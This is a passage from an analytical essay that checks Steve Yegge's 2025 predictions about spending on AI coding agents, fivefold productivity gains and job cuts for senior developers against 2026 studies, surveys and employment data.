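That would take a very large increase. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 3.6 times between mid-2025 and August 2026, using the midpoint of each range. Two more increases of that size would bring spending to around $32,000 a year, well below most US salaries. Gartner's forecasts are also inconsistent about prices. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost of running AI for each agent workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, but this time it assumed that model prices were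 falling and that more complicated work would outweigh the savings. The August forecast is closer to Yegge's argument and to how prices moved that summer.

### The amount, the timing and the warning

Yegge's figure for average spending on agents per developer was far too high. He overestimated how many agents people would run and for how many hours. His hourly price for agent work was not the main problem, since OpenAI's figures imply a higher one.

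Yegge's timing was too early for all but a few of the heaviest users. He wanted companies to find $50,000 a year, or $200 per working day, by the end of 2025, or by mid-2026 with his six-month extension. Even OpenAI's median researcher passed $200 a day only between June and late August 2026. Yegge's forecast for fleets was more accurate. Some individuals were spending thousands of dollars a day by March 2026, and OpenAI's median researcher was using that much, at list prices, by October.

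His warning about budgets was the most accurate of the three, although it came true a year late. In March 2025 he wrote that companies had just finished planning their 2026 fiscal year and had almost certainly left this spending out. The omission hardly mattered to most of them at first, because an average of $50 to $60 a month was not much more than they already paid for coding assistants. The shortfalls came in the next round of budgets. Tyagi said in June 2026 that companies were often using up their money earlier than expected, and by then Uber had spent a year's budget in a few months.

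## The claims of fivefold productivity and an advantage for junior developers

By 2026, developers using AI were producing much more code than before, but the gain shrank at each step between writing code and releasing software. In the largest study, lines of code rose about 17-fold but releases rose only 30%, far less than the fivefold gain Yegge had told companies to expect. His forecast that juniors would come out ahead of reluctant seniors has little support so far. AI helped both groups about equally at one company that researchers followed closely, and jobs for the youngest developers had begun disappearing before he wrote.

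### The arithmetic

Yegge wrote that each wave, beginning with chat, is "conservatively about 5x as productive as the previous wave". He thought each wave's gain could reach tenfold if the next wave didn't overtake it first. He didn't multiply the gains together, but they compound quickly, and the totals don't match what the essay says about budgets.

| Wave | Output by the fivefold rule (hand coding = 1) | Gain in the essay's budget section |
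|---|---|---|
| Chat coding | 5 | none given |
| Coding agents | 25 | 2, with two agents |
| Agent clusters | 125 | about 5, by the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Agent fleets | 625 | none given |

A developer who was 625 times as productive would do two and a half years of hand coding in a day. The budget figures may assume a developer who already uses chat, but the rule would then give 5 for agents and 25 for clusters, still well above the budget figures of 2 and 5. Perhaps Yegge meant the rule to cover only coding and the budget figures to cover the whole job. The budget figures are the fairer test because he used them to persuade companies to spend money.

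In his Las Vegas talk later in 2025, Yegge put the productivity gain at 30% from completions and three to five times from chat. For agents, he relied on a second-hand report from OpenAI that developers who had adopted Codex were supposedly ten times as productive as their peers. Early adopters are often unusually productive already, so some of that difference may not be due to the tool.

### From code written to software people use

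"Productivity" can mean the code a developer writes, the changes a team accepts into its product, the software it releases or the value users get from it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used Microsoft's records to see when developers adopted each AI tool, then matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

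The table shows the combined effect of completions, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended.

| Measure | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Only lines of code rose by anything close to the 25 times Yegge gives for agents. Completions alone raised commits by about 40%, close to his figure of 30%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought commits to 2.4 times the original level, or about 1.7 times the level with completions alone. By his rule, this step should have multiplied output by around 20, because it spans both chat and agents.

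Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating software production as a chain of stages. Each stage combines material from the one before with other work, such as review. Suppose AI multiplies the incoming material by *A*, while the human effort at that stage stays the same. The researchers estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In their model, the stage's output then grows by a factor of

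1 / ∛(θ/*A*³ + 1 − θ)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the stage depends on incoming material. If θ is 0.5, five times as much code raises output by 26%, and unlimited code raises it by barely more. If θ is 0.9, unlimited code still only slightly more than doubles output. A fivefold gain needs a θ above 0.99, unless AI also takes over the human part of the stage. The researchers chose the elasticity to fit the same shrinking gains that the model explains, so the model is a plausible account of them and not separate proof.

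The researchers also looked for benefits to users in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. More new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

This study provides little evidence about the private software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, which was Yegge's main subject.

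### A company that ordered doubled output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The study examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a little more than double. Other changes at the company may have caused some of that increase. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact figure is uncertain, and two alternative methods gave smaller gains.

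As the number of pull requests rose, the median one also grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not go up.

That last result offers limited reassurance, because developers reverse a change only if somebody notices the fault, and human review became lighter. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and a larger share of those reviews were approvals without a comment. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

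The company was a favourable test of Yegge's forecast because it paid for AI tools with no limit on tokens. By April 2026 its spending on Claude Code had reached $856 per developer per month, or about $10,000 a year. Yegge had forecast a fivefold gain by the end of 2025, or mid-2026 with his extension, but the company had only just doubled its pull requests. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, although Yegge had expected agent fleets to work through "vast mountain ranges of enterprise legacy code".

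### The most enthusiastic users

Anthropic's staff come closest to the fivefold figure. Compared with 2021–2024, the average contributor merged 2.5 times as much code in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. If productivity is measured by merged code, Yegge's forecast came true there within his extra six months.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate how much more research this represented (Kwa 2026). Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, the gain would then be the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. Kwa lowered the estimate to about 2.5 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. The figure would be nearer 2 if AI uses almost twice as many lines to do the same job. Others at METR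 disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

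### What developers report

Workers' estimates of their own gains from AI are also lower than Yegge's. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need.

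Even these answers may be too high. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. That result is now largely out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants chose not to submit some tasks for the same reason.

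Better models also raise productivity within a single wave. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot covered one task, speeding up a program that trains a model.

Surveys by the software company Atlassian suggest that large time savings became less common. In 2025, 68% of developers told Atlassian that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the share saving at least ten hours was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Developers who fill the time they save with more work might report no saving, so the drop doesn't prove that output fell. But saving ten hours of a 40-hour week makes someone only a third more productive, while a fivefold gain would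 save 32 hours.

### When the rest of the business can't keep up

In April 2026 Yegge suggested why faster coding might not benefit a company. A friend in Australia had told him about a business that made its engineers five times as fast, but the colleagues who ran its campaigns asked them to slow down. The engineers offered to speed up those colleagues with AI too. The colleagues refused because they took the offer as a demand to do five days' work in one.

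If the story is accurate, one engineering department reached Yegge's figure. But the story also undercuts the claim that mattered most to his readers in 2025, that the money was "incredibly well spent" and companies would surprise and delight their customers, because a company that can't use the extra software gets little for the $50,000 it spends per developer.

The story also can't explain most of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between gains in commits and the much smaller gains in releases. The developers they studied worked largely on public projects, many of which have no marketing department to delay releases, so much of the delay must come from software development itself.

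### Juniors and reluctant seniors

The essay's title refers to its argument about whose jobs would be cut to pay for the agents. Yegge expected companies that couldn't otherwise afford tokens to cut jobs, and implied that engineering was the only sensible place to do it. He argued that juniors were adopting AI faster and cost less, so companies would keep them and dismiss seniors who refused to use it. His evidence was anecdotal, and included a story about a developer who sent a director a PDF on why the company should abandon AI.

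This argument conflicts with his rule that an agent is worth about as much as a junior developer. An agent cost $20,000 to $25,000 a year at the prices he gave, less than a typical American junior's salary. A company short of money could therefore buy agents and stop hiring juniors. Juniors have an advantage only if enthusiasm matters more than experience when running agents.

Chris Coyier, a web developer who responded to the essay, thought that people who deeply understand a system, and can fix and prevent its problems, would remain "as valuable as ever". Yegge partly agreed in Las Vegas, where he said that senior engineers would be the ones to steer agents through a large codebase.

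The software consultancy Thoughtworks made a better case for juniors after a retreat on the future of the profession (quoted in Willison, 2026). It argued that AI shortens the time when a new hire costs more than they contribute, and that juniors use the tools better because they have fewer habits to unlearn. It was most worried about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. These were impressions from a private discussion and were not backed by data.

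Study results have become less favourable to juniors as the tools have changed. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier study of an AI coding assistant at three companies found that less experienced developers adopted it more and gained more from it. At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for seniors and 39% for staff engineers, the next rank up. These differences were not statistically significant. Managers gained the most, at about 86%, probably because many had been writing little code.

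Yegge's later observations also weaken the claim that juniors adopt AI faster. In late 2025 he spoke to two very similar companies. At one, the juniors took up AI and the seniors rejected it, and at the other the reverse happened. The juniors who refused thought AI was capable of taking their jobs, while the seniors who refused thought it wasn't good enough to do their work.

### Employment of younger and older developers

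Employment data for 2025 runs counter to Yegge's forecast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers did not fall similarly.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. It began around the release of ChatGPT, but interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting back after years of rapid hiring. After the researchers allowed for shocks that affected a whole company equally, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell 13% in relative terms. But a company that stops recruiting graduates to save money would produce much the same pattern without AI. The data also ends four months after the essay,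 before the cost of tokens had affected most companies, so it doesn't show how they responded to that cost.

Yegge said in April 2026 that the industry had been in a hiring freeze for 18 months, which would mean it began around October 2024, before Claude Code existed. A freeze shuts out people looking for their first job while mostly sparing those who already have one, so it can hurt juniors even if no employer has decided that seniors are better with AI.

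He and his colleagues mention one example that resembles Yegge's forecast, in which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. This supports Yegge's warning to people who refuse AI, but not his claims that they would mostly be senior developers and that companies would cut them to pay for tokens. At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while output per developer roughly doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half, even as spending on tokens rose sharply.
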